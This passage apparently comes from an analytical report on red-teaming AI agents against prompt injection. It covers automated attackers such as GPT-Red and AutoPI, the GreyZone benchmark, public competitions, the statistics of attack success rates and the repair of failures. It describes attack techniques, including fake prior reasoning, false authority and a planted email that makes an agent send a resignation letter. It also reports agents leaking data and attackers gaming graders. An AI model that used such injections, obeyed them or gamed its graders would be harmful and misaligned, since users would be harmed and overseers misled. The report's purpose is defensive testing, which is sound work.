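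It is also unclear what the 13 percent measures. OpenAI's announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while the paper refers to an average attack success rate. It can't be the competition's rate per attempt, because attacks succeeded in at most 8.5 percent of attempts against any model. Wallace and colleagues explain that they removed the human-written attack from each environment and had a model write a new one. This suggests that they compared individual human attacks with the final attack that GPT-Red chose after its rehearsals. If they had instead counted a scenario as broken whenever any of the 464 people succeeded, the human figure might have been much higher.

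When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the humans. It did significantly better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of the difference between 13 and 84 percent therefore comes from practicing on the target, which a human tester could also do, and only part comes from GPT-Red's training.

The scoring could also affect the comparison. Participants had to cause the harmful action and conceal it. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, explains on its page *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an attack is more dangerous if that response gives no sign of it. The comparison is fair only if OpenAI's copy of the competition also required GPT-Red to do both.

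A better comparison would give specialists and GPT-Red the same scenarios, access to the target, budget in money or time, and measure of success. GPT-Red might well do better, since it can practice without tiring. The existing result supports only the conclusion that GPT-Red finds working attacks in most unfamiliar scenarios against a model that resisted most of the human attacks. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that this result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

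### What GPT-Red does poorly

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks that seek prohibited content. The last is a large gap for a developer worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI relies on other methods for jailbreaks, including its separate search for universal ones.

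MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that GPT-Red is weak at back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would find easy. This may be a limit of GPT-Red's training and not of automation in general. In one experiment in *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker extracted confidential figures from an office assistant in five messages, after the assistant had refused the first request.

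Both automated attackers and human testers can find new kinds of attack. GPT-Red discovered one, new to OpenAI's researchers, that disguises an instruction as the target's own earlier reasoning. After MIT Technology Review published its article, an unconnected team told the magazine that it had developed a very similar attack at around the same time, for a competition that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says that GPT-Red discovered the attack before the team first described its version publicly, and has updated its paper to acknowledge the team's work.

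GPT-Red's clearest advantage is persistence. One of its creators told the magazine that it is very good, compared with a human tester, at finding exactly which version of an attack works best. People still find attacks that it misses, so OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a person found and asks for all the variations. This division of labour makes sense for the email assistant, since a fraud investigator might notice that employees trust messages about unpaid invoices, and the program could then test hundreds of versions of that idea.

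### High success from a few tricks

An attacker that succeeds in most scenarios can still be a poor tester. Suppose the email assistant resists five kinds of deception but is always fooled by a sixth. A program that tries only the first five will give the assistant a perfect score, while one that tries only the sixth will give it a terrible score. Developers can use the second result to repair that weakness, but they will learn nothing about the other five.

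Google's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, suggest that a general adaptive attacker can underuse an effective technique. The model withstood such an attacker in 60 percent of scenarios, but in only 36 percent when the attacker had to use one particular technique, which the general attacker was also free to use.

Damianakis and Psounis designed their attacker, AutoPI, to produce varied attacks. Its catalogue sorts injections by how an attacker constructs the text, with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 finer variants. For each scenario, a language model writes one attack for every variant. When an attack fails, a second model uses the record to diagnose why, and the first model uses the diagnosis to write another attack of the same type. AutoPI needs no training and no access to the target's internals. By default, it stops at the first success in each scenario.

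The researchers compared two versions of AutoPI with other attackers on AgentDojo, using Qwen3.6-35B as the target. One version works through the whole catalogue, and the other only refines AgentDojo's standard attack text.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that succeeded at least once (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack text, used once | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, whole catalogue | 42.9% | 31 |
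| PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, refining the standard text | 68.2% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI did with the whole catalogue, but succeeded with ten fewer techniques. More than 99 percent of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer who used only this attacker would learn a lot about false authority but little about some other techniques, such as giving instructions in another language, which succeeded only for AutoPI.

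The results depend partly on how the researchers counted. They wrote the catalogue, used it to generate AutoPI's attacks and used it again to measure variety, which favours their own program. To reduce this bias, they used another model to label every successful attack and withheld which program had written it. They also compared equal numbers of successful attacks, which narrowed AutoPI's lead over PIMiner to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. A measure of variety that did not use the catalogue gave mixed results, and PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI when the comparison included all scenarios. AutoPI clearly uses more of the techniques in its own catalogue, but it is less certain that its attacks are more varied by other measures.

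Haiku 5.5 was a much harder target. AutoPI with the whole catalogue broke 6 of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each broke 5. The standard text alone had broken 4. With so few successes, the differences could easily be due to chance.

Variety matters most when developers train models on the attacks. In a study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added machine-generated attacks to a model's training, but these attacks clustered around two patterns. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. Training on AutoPI's more varied attacks could plausibly produce a more robust model, but Damianakis and Psounis have not yet tested this.

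No comparable count of techniques exists for GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps private. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of its attacks by reading them. Using many defenders should make the attacks less repetitive, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

### Checking whether an attack really worked

An automated attacker also needs a reliable way to recognise success, or it will pursue false alarms. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it rewards the attacker for anything the grader accepts. In one of OpenAI's training exercises, the defender had to avoid certain symbols. An attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation, though a person would probably have dismissed it. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

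Companies that buy automated testing have a similar problem. If a service finds nothing, the product may be secure or the service may have attacked it poorly. If it reports a successful attack, the agent may only have claimed to do something it never did. GreyZone, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, therefore tests the testing services. It can connect to the services Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam.

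GreyZone contains ten working applications and 46 attack scenarios. One application is an email assistant, which an attacker can try to make leak mail or send phishing messages. Each scenario specifies a rule the application must uphold, what the attacker can reach and how many messages the attacker may send. A separate program then inspects the application's records. For example, it looks for customer data in the outgoing mail if the goal is to leak that data by email, or checks whether a payment has changed to refunded if the goal is an unauthorised refund. It ignores records that existed before the attack and lists crashes separately from failed attacks.

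The benchmark stores the service's verdict alongside the independent one, so researchers can see where the two differ. Zhou and colleagues have published only two runs so far, both with Promptfoo. In the first, Promptfoo sent ten messages to a coding agent that had access to a secret key. The agent refused to reveal the key, and the independent check found no leak. In the second, Promptfoo used an ordinary employee's account to ask an office assistant for confidential figures about a planned acquisition. The assistant accepted an unverified claim of permission, obtained the figures from another agent and posted them in a shared group, where the independent check found all three protected values.

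Two runs are too few to show how often commercial services misjudge success, and Zhou and colleagues do not give an error rate. For now, GreyZone offers a method that any buyer can copy, for example by checking whether a reported leak contains a marker planted in the mailbox.

### Public competitions

Large competitions offer a variety of human attackers that no single company employs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes an earlier one-month event in which participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attacks on agents based on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about one in 30, caused a policy violation. Organisers can also turn the attacks into tests for later models. Anthropic and Google both replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

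Gray Swan began its largest competition yet, on indirect prompt injection, on 20 October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios were due each week until 2 November. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that a person must stay in charge of each agent under test. Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. Participants work in simulated environments, which the company monitors for signs that an agent has escaped.

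Finding enough skilled participants is becoming harder. When Gray Swan launched its platform in 2024, clever testers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and the most successful participant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that attacks on agents need much more technical skill and that fewer people are now both able and willing to carry them out. The community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company did not work to keep them involved. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in the platform, but admitting that capable testers are scarcer does not obviously help him sell it.

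Participants in competitions can also choose their targets. If nobody broke a scenario, it may be secure, or participants may have put little effort into it because it looked too hard for the prize. An automated attacker can attack every scenario the same number of times, which makes a low success rate easier to interpret.

### Deep tests that developers can repeat

Human testers can't repeat a deep search exactly. If two specialists attack the email assistant in March, by September they will have learned from that round, and one of them may have left. A developer can store an automated attacker and run it unchanged against the March and September versions of the assistant, which gives a targeted test some of the comparability of a benchmark.

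OpenAI has used GPT-Red in this way to attack a series of models, beginning with GPT-5.3, in the scenarios from the public competition. Its success rate fell with each new model, to below 4 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6. None of the stored human attacks from the same competition still work on GPT-5.6. However, GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 should be interpreted with caution because OpenAI had trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks. A developer therefore also needs a second attacker that is not used in training.

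Automated attackers can also test many scenarios in depth. Using its whole catalogue, AutoPI made 305,400 attempts across 946 AgentDojo scenarios, an average of 323 per scenario. This took about 96 hours of graphics processor time, or roughly six minutes per scenario. The researchers ran the target, an open model, on their own machines, and a company that pays for each use of a leading model would spend more. Damianakis and Psounis left out the strongest models because attacking them hundreds of times per scenario with four programs would have exceeded their budget.

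Automated attackers ease the trade-off between searching one scenario thoroughly and sampling many lightly, as long as a program can check for the failure, such as mail leaving a mailbox. The main limit becomes how many realistic scenarios and reliable success checks people can build, rather than how many attacks they can write. When an expert finds a new kind of attack, a program can try variations of it in every scenario and repeat the search on each new version of the product.

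## What does each kind of test prove, and how should effort be divided between them?

A targeted test can show that a failure exists and roughly how much effort it takes to find. A comprehensive test estimates how often a defined set of attacks succeeds. Neither can prove that no failure remains. Automation reduces the effort both require, but they still provide different evidence. If a program breaks the email assistant after 300 attempts on one scenario, the supplier learns that this scenario can fail but not how many others can. If 2 percent of the attacks in a fixed plan succeed, the supplier has a success rate for that plan but still doesn't know how much better a skilled attacker would do.

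*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) accepts red teaming as an "existence proof" that needs no numbers. It objects to comparing attack success rates without stating what population of attacks the rates describe.

### What one search reveals about cost

Two specialists find a way to make the email assistant forward private mail after 60 hours of work. Another team might need far less time or far more. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, this one search gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the average search time of 16 to about 2,400 hours. Results from ten separate teams that averaged 60 hours would narrow the interval to between 35 and 125 hours.

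If the specialists work for 160 hours and find nothing, the same assumption implies that a team like theirs would need at least 53 hours on average to succeed. This applies only to people with the same skills, access and ideas, and a different team might succeed in its first hour with a method these two never considered.

### How small rates add up

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05 percent of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a chance of at least one success of about 39 percent in 1,000 attempts and 99.3 percent in 10,000. A success rate this low may therefore still offer little protection against an attacker who can automate the attempts.

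Real attempts are not independent, however, partly because success rates can differ widely between scenarios. If attempts succeed 5 percent of the time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, the average is still 0.05 percent. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen scenario then has only a 1 percent chance of success, not 39 percent. An attacker who knows which scenario is weak has a 40 percent chance after just ten attempts.

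Attempts also influence each other. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts, and attackers who lose their accounts after 20 failures do worse. The formula works best for many unconnected attackers who each try once.

### What a clean result rules out

The same formula shows how much a tester can conclude from finding no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 2,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.15 percent.

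Even a 0.15 percent failure rate would mean 1,500 successful attacks a year if the assistant receives a million hostile messages in that time. A single failure in the 2,000 tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.24 percent. The supplier would need to run three million tests without a failure to lower that bound to one in a million.

The bound also applies only to the population the testers sampled. A bound from 2,000 attacks in English does not cover attacks in Malay, nor does one from a random sample of known attacks cover new ones. If the supplier repairs each failure and reruns the same 2,000 cases until they all pass, the bound no longer holds, because the supplier has fitted the product to those cases.

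### Three rates and two rankings

The choice of rate can decide which of two products looks safer. For example, a supplier tests two versions of the assistant on 100 scenarios. Attacks on version A succeed 1 percent of the time in every scenario. Attacks on version B succeed 40 percent of the time in five scenarios and never in the other 95.

| Measure | Version A | Version B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
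| Share of attempts that succeed | 1% | 2% | A |
| Share of scenarios broken within 100 attempts | 63% | 5% | B |
| Worst case (success rate per attempt in the weakest scenario) | 1% | 40% | A |

The right measure depends on the attacker. The rate per attempt matters most when a fraudster sends one message to each of a million people. The rate per scenario is a better measure when a persistent attacker wants one particular thing, and the worst case is better when the attacker already knows the weak spot. Version B may be easier to repair, since its failures are concentrated in five scenarios and show up quickly.

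Researchers sometimes compare different measures by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported a success rate of 89 percent for a new jailbreak method and 31 percent for an older one. The paper's researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the new method and counted the best one, but generated only one answer with the older method. If each answer to a request had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers would be 98 percent, so repetition alone could explain a large gap.

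In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 requests to an older open model without any jailbreak. They repeated each request 50 times with the model's randomness set very high, and for 83 percent of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, although the two studies used different graders. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Only one of the ten requests about politics clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A success rate on such requests therefore partly measures how often a model answers acceptable questions.

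### Grader error at low rates

The earlier example, in which grading errors nearly doubled a success rate of 1 percent, follows from a general formula:

reported rate = (share of real successes recognised × true rate) + (share of failed attacks wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

With the same grader, which recognises 90 percent of real successes and wrongly flags 1 percent of failed attacks, a true success rate of 0.05 percent appears as 1.04 percent. About 96 percent of the flagged answers are false alarms. A model that resisted every attack would score 1.00 percent, and a model with twice the true rate would score 1.09 percent. An ordinary change in the grader's error rate could hide the small differences that matter. OpenAI acknowledges that the automatic labels in its replays of real conversations may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

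Using the same grader for every model doesn't solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail 50 percent of the time. The grader judges 80 percent of each system's answers correctly, but its mistakes differ in kind between the two, so one appears to fail 46 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. They also cite a real case in which two graders often mistook one model's safe answers for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models. They recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each model and each method of attack.

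### Testing to find faults and testing by expected use

Software engineers have long argued about whether to test by hunting for faults or by sampling ordinary use. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls these approaches debug testing and operational testing. Debug testers choose the inputs they think most likely to cause a failure. Operational testers draw inputs at random, with the frequencies they expect in real use. The paper compares how reliable the program is under each approach once the developers have repaired every failure found.

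For each group of failures that a single repair would remove, their model defines q as the chance that an input in ordinary use triggers one of these failures, and d as the chance that a debug test does. After T tests, the group's expected contribution to the failure rate is q(1 − d)ᵀ with debug testing and q(1 − q)ᵀ with operational testing. Debug testing is therefore better when d is greater than q.

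If the tests differ in cost, the comparison depends on how many of each the budget allows. When the probabilities are small, debug testing is better if d times the number of debug tests exceeds q times the number of operational tests. Suppose a weakness in the email assistant affects one ordinary message in 10,000 (q), and a specialist's test has a 1 in 50 chance of triggering it (d). If the budget covers either ten specialist tests or 1,000 ordinary ones, the products are 0.2 and 0.1, so specialist tests are the better choice even though each costs 100 times as much.

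When a program has several faults, the answer can change as testing continues. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one large fault that causes a failure in 0.1 percent of uses and 19 small faults that each cause a failure in 0.01 percent. In their example, debug testers are good at finding the large fault but very poor at finding the small ones.

| Number of tests | Expected failure rate after debug testing | Expected failure rate after operational testing |
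|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| 400 | 0.226% | 0.250% |
| 1,318 | 0.193% | 0.193% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Debug testing is better at first because it soon finds the large fault. Operational testing later overtakes it by gradually finding the small faults. A real tester would not know when to switch, because the right moment depends on faults that nobody has found yet.

Debug testers can also find many failures without making the program much more reliable, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare". In another example, a program fails in 1.5 percent of uses, and the goal is 1 percent. One large fault accounts for 1 percentage point, and five small ones account for 0.1 each. To reach the goal, testers must find either the large fault or all five small ones. Debug testers have an even chance of finding each small fault, 500 times the rate at which it causes failures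 in use, but their intuition doesn't help them find the large one. With six tests, they reach the goal 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent for operational testing.

Frankl and colleagues assume that testers notice every failure, that repairs always work and that all failures are equally serious. They also assume that q stays fixed, which doesn't hold in security testing. Once an attacker learns that an odd phrase makes the email assistant forward mail, that phrase is no longer rare. Testing by expected use is therefore well suited to accidents, such as deleting the wrong folder, but much less so to attacks.

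A targeted stress test is a form of debug testing. A comprehensive test that samples a coverage grid usually is too, because the testers divide the possible inputs into groups and draw from each regardless of how common it is. OpenAI's replays of real conversations are closer to operational testing. When OpenAI compares two models, it accepts a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in each category and does not correct for the number of categories. With ten independent categories and no real change, at least one would appear to change about 65 percent of the time. This approach is reasonable if every apparent change prompts a closer look, but an apparent change alone is weak evidence of an improvement.

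Debug testing may make a product extremely reliable, but Frankl and colleagues point out that it cannot demonstrate that reliability. A supplier that spends its whole budget on targeted tests may make its assistant safer but still have no defensible estimate of how safe it is.

### The chance of a new kind of failure

A tester also wants to know whether another week of testing would reveal something new. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to the problem ecologists face when they survey a rainforest. They can't catch every insect, so they use the species they have caught to estimate how many they have missed. In software testing, each input corresponds to an insect and each type of behaviour to a species.

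The simplest estimate, known as Good–Turing, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose 2,000 random attacks on the email assistant cause 60 failures of 14 types, six of which appear only once. The chance that the next attack reveals a new type is about 6/2,000, or 0.3 percent, and the expected number of new types in another 1,000 attacks is at most about three. If every type had appeared several times, the estimate would be zero, suggesting that more testing of this kind would find little new.

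The reasoning is that types that were hard to find give information about those that are even harder to find. Böhme tested it on six security-critical programs with a fuzzer, a tool that searches for failures by generating huge numbers of inputs. The fuzzer adapts to what it finds, which breaks the assumption of random sampling, but the estimates still became more accurate as the fuzzer ran.

Small samples are a bigger problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces a mathematical guarantee for the estimate. With 2,000 observations and 95 percent confidence, it allows an error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large to support an estimate of 0.3 percent. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the real error may be much smaller, but a tester shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low. The estimate depends on how the testers define a type. If they count every injected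 email as the same type, they will soon stop finding new types. The estimate also doesn't indicate how serious the next type will be.

A tester who checks the estimate every day and stops as soon as it drops below a target may be stopping on a lucky day. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound that remains valid however often the tester checks. The method is like following a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below the target. The gambler gains money after each test that finds no new type and loses money after each test that finds one. The tester can stop when the gambler reaches $20, because the probability of ever reaching $20 would be at most 5 percent if the chance of a new type were still above the target. The method spreads the money over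 many bets that start at different times, so that a run of early discoveries doesn't ruin the gambler.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 categories. It needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish even that the chance of an unseen type of failure was below 10 percent.

They also tried a cheap, imperfect grader and checked its work against correct labels for a sample of sessions. This reduced the number of correct labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. If a person needs ten minutes for each correct label, the supplier saves about 358 hours of work but pays for 5,898 extra sessions.

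In these experiments, a language model identified the failures, and any session with a high success score counted as free of failure. An attack could therefore have gone unnoticed if the user's task still appeared complete. The method also requires test sessions that resemble later use or differ from it in a known way. Li and colleagues can correct for a tester who deliberately chooses more banking tasks than customers do, but nobody knows what correction to make for future attackers.

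### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Good–Turing estimates the chance of a new type of failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead predict how bad the worst of 100,000 requests will be from a test of only 1,000. Counting failures doesn't help if none of the 1,000 requests produces one, so they measure how close each request comes, based on how often it would produce the harmful answer if someone sent it many times.

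They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the sample, so a few unusual requests can distort the forecast.

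Jones and colleagues tested it with requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer whose tests have found no failures can still use such a forecast to decide what to test more thoroughly.

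Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. Measuring the probability of any useful answer requires many repetitions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a way to estimate such small probabilities by sampling the model's internal activity, and its results could be used in these forecasts. The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same population as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, or forecasts for more than about 1,000 times as many requests as in the sample.

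The forecasts can also help testers spend a fixed budget. In one experiment, the researchers chose between a cheap attacking model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per request. Using the forecasts led to the right choice in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. When one option's risk was more than 100 times the other's, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

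### How to divide 1,000 tester hours

No formula can determine how much time each kind of test should get, because the most important inputs are guesses. A worked example can show which guesses matter. The supplier of the email assistant has 1,000 tester hours before a release. It sets aside 200 for checking repairs and divides the rest into eight blocks of 100.

In the invented figures used earlier to rank the scenarios, mail forwarding costs $200,000 a year, the self-copying email $80,000 and the other three scenarios $270,000 together. Specialists who spend a 100-hour block on a severe scenario have an even chance of finding and repairing its weakness, so each targeted block halves that scenario's remaining expected loss. Each comprehensive block removes 30 percent of the remaining expected loss from the other three scenarios. The table shows the annual loss that each successive block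 would prevent.

| Block of 100 hours | Mail forwarding (targeted) | Self-copying email (targeted) | Other three scenarios (comprehensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100,000 | $40,000 | $81,000 |
| Second | $50,000 | $20,000 | $57,000 |
| Third | $25,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Fourth | $12,500 | $5,000 | $28,000 |
| Fifth | $6,250 | $2,500 | $19,000 |

The eight most valuable blocks are three for mail forwarding, one for the self-copying email and four for comprehensive testing. The supplier therefore spends 400 hours on targeted tests, 400 on comprehensive tests and 200 on checking repairs. If testers spend half of the comprehensive hours reading answers, at one minute each, they can judge 12,000 answers. If none of 12,000 random attacks succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.025 percent.

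The split depends heavily on how often the self-copying email occurs, which nobody knows. At the higher of the two earlier estimates (once in 500 years, or $800,000 a year), that scenario would get 400 hours, mail forwarding would get 200, and comprehensive testing would get only 200.

The division of hours also depends on the specialists' skill. If 100 hours give them a 10 percent chance of finding a weakness instead of 50 percent, the calculation results in 500 hours for comprehensive testing, 300 for mail forwarding and none for the self-copying email. That would break the earlier rule that every severe scenario gets tested, so the supplier should reserve some hours for each severe scenario and look for better specialists.

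The supplier should also revise the split as results come in. If the comprehensive test keeps finding types of failure that appear only once, more sampling is worthwhile. If it finds only familiar types, the remaining hours are probably better spent on specialists who will try something different. A release threshold can also set a minimum number of tests. To show that attacks succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time, a supplier needs at least 3,000 random tests without a failure.

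Targeted testing should usually come first, while there is still time to repair the serious weaknesses it finds. The final comprehensive test should use the version the supplier intends to release, because a rate measured before the last repairs applies to a version customers won't use.

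## How do test results become fixes, and do the fixes hold?

When an attack on the email assistant succeeds, the supplier can easily block that exact email, but a reworded version may work just as well. The supplier therefore has to find out what made the attack possible, make a change that also stops similar attacks, and check that the assistant is still useful.

### The repair cycle

Suppose testers report that a stranger's email made the assistant forward salary records. An engineer first tries to reproduce the failure on the same version of the product with the same settings. A few attempts aren't enough because the assistant's outputs vary. If the attack works once in 50 attempts on average, there is an 82 percent chance that ten attempts will all fail, and the engineer may wrongly dismiss the report.

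Some reports turn out to be wrong. SecurityWeek describes how Anthropic checked a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken its Fable 5 model. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous content. Outsiders can't check this last finding because they can't see the usage records.

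The engineer then rates how serious the failure is. For a jailbreak, the rating depends partly on whether the attacker gained anything unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* discusses a reported bypass in which the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same work on less capable models, many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported example added little danger, but weaker evidence about the technique, which somebody might use on a task that the other models can't do. A careful developer therefore also tries the technique on harder tasks.

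Developers have not agreed on a scale for these ratings. Anthropic has proposed one so that companies and governments can discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with industry partners on a common rating system. A shared scale would also make it easier to notice when a developer rates its own failures leniently.

The engineer finds the cause by switching off the layers one at a time and repeating the attack. In the salary case, the model followed the stranger's instructions, the filter did not flag the email, the permissions let the assistant write to any address, and nobody had to approve the message. Changing any of these could have stopped the leak. In earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI let AISI disable selected layers to probe the parts separately.

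The cause of a security failure can also lie partly in ordinary software. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI combined conventional flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Retraining and retesting a model would almost certainly take longer, so OpenAI probably blocked the attack without retraining the model.

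After the fix, the engineer repeats the original attack, then tries reworded versions, and then the same idea through an attachment or a calendar invitation. Someone who did not design the fix should write these variants. If none of 300 random variants succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate for attacks of this kind is about 1 percent. The engineer also sends legitimate messages that resemble the attack, such as a manager's email asking for a file, to check that the system does not refuse them. The attacks and the legitimate messages then go into the regression suite, and the supplier monitors live use for further attacks and a rise in complaints.

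### Four repairs for the email assistant

The supplier could retrain the model, add a classifier, narrow a permission or require confirmation. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Repair | Speed | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model to ignore instructions in emails | Weeks | Computing power, and new tests of everything else the model does | Unfamiliar attacks, and occasional failures on familiar ones |
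| Add a classifier that screens incoming mail | Days | Extra computing for every email, and false alarms | Attacks that look like ordinary business mail |
| Let the assistant send mail only within the firm | Hours | Employees have to write to customers themselves | Leaks to a hijacked account inside the firm, and deleted mail |
| Ask the owner to approve every outgoing message | Days | Constant interruptions | Messages that the owner approves without reading |

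The narrower permission is the most dependable of the four because ordinary software enforces it, even if the injected email has completely fooled the model. Classifiers can help a great deal but still let some attacks through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how many harmful mistakes its models make with and without a policy that tells them when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI tested the models in realistic workplace applications, including email, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

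| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented about four fifths of the unauthorised transactions but only about a third of the unauthorised messages, which matter more for an email assistant. The policy is an instruction, so it works only when the model recognises that an action needs approval. These tests were hard because the tasks were confusing, and the policy might help less against an email written to deceive the model.

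Software that asks for the owner's approval before every message depends on the owner's attention rather than the model's judgement. If the owner approves 40 messages a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, a malicious one will appear about once in 250 working days. By then, the owner may have stopped reading the messages before approving them.

A sensible supplier would restrict the permission on the day of the report, adjust the classifier that week and retrain the model for the next version. It could then lift the restriction in a test environment to check whether the other layers stop the attack, and should keep the restriction if they don't.

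### ChatGPT Atlas's response loop

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) explains how the company turns newly discovered attacks into fixes.

The loop starts with an automated attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, that tests prompt injections on a simulation of the agent. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

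OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on successful attacks, giving priority to those that the current version fails to resist. Engineers also study the record of each attack for weaknesses in monitoring, the model's safety instructions and other safeguards. The December update included a retrained model for all Atlas users and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI can also imitate real attackers' techniques and put them through the same loop.

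OpenAI's main advantage over outside attackers is that its own attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't judge how much the update helped. Its advice to users suggests that considerable risk remains. It recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites when it doesn't need an account, checking confirmation requests carefully, and avoiding broad instructions such as telling the agent to handle email however it likes. Limiting the agent's access reduces the damage when an attack succeeds.

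### Training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI has used it on each production model since GPT-5.3, with progressively stronger automated attackers. For GPT-5.6, the attacks came from the finished version of GPT-Red, which was trained by competing against defending models.

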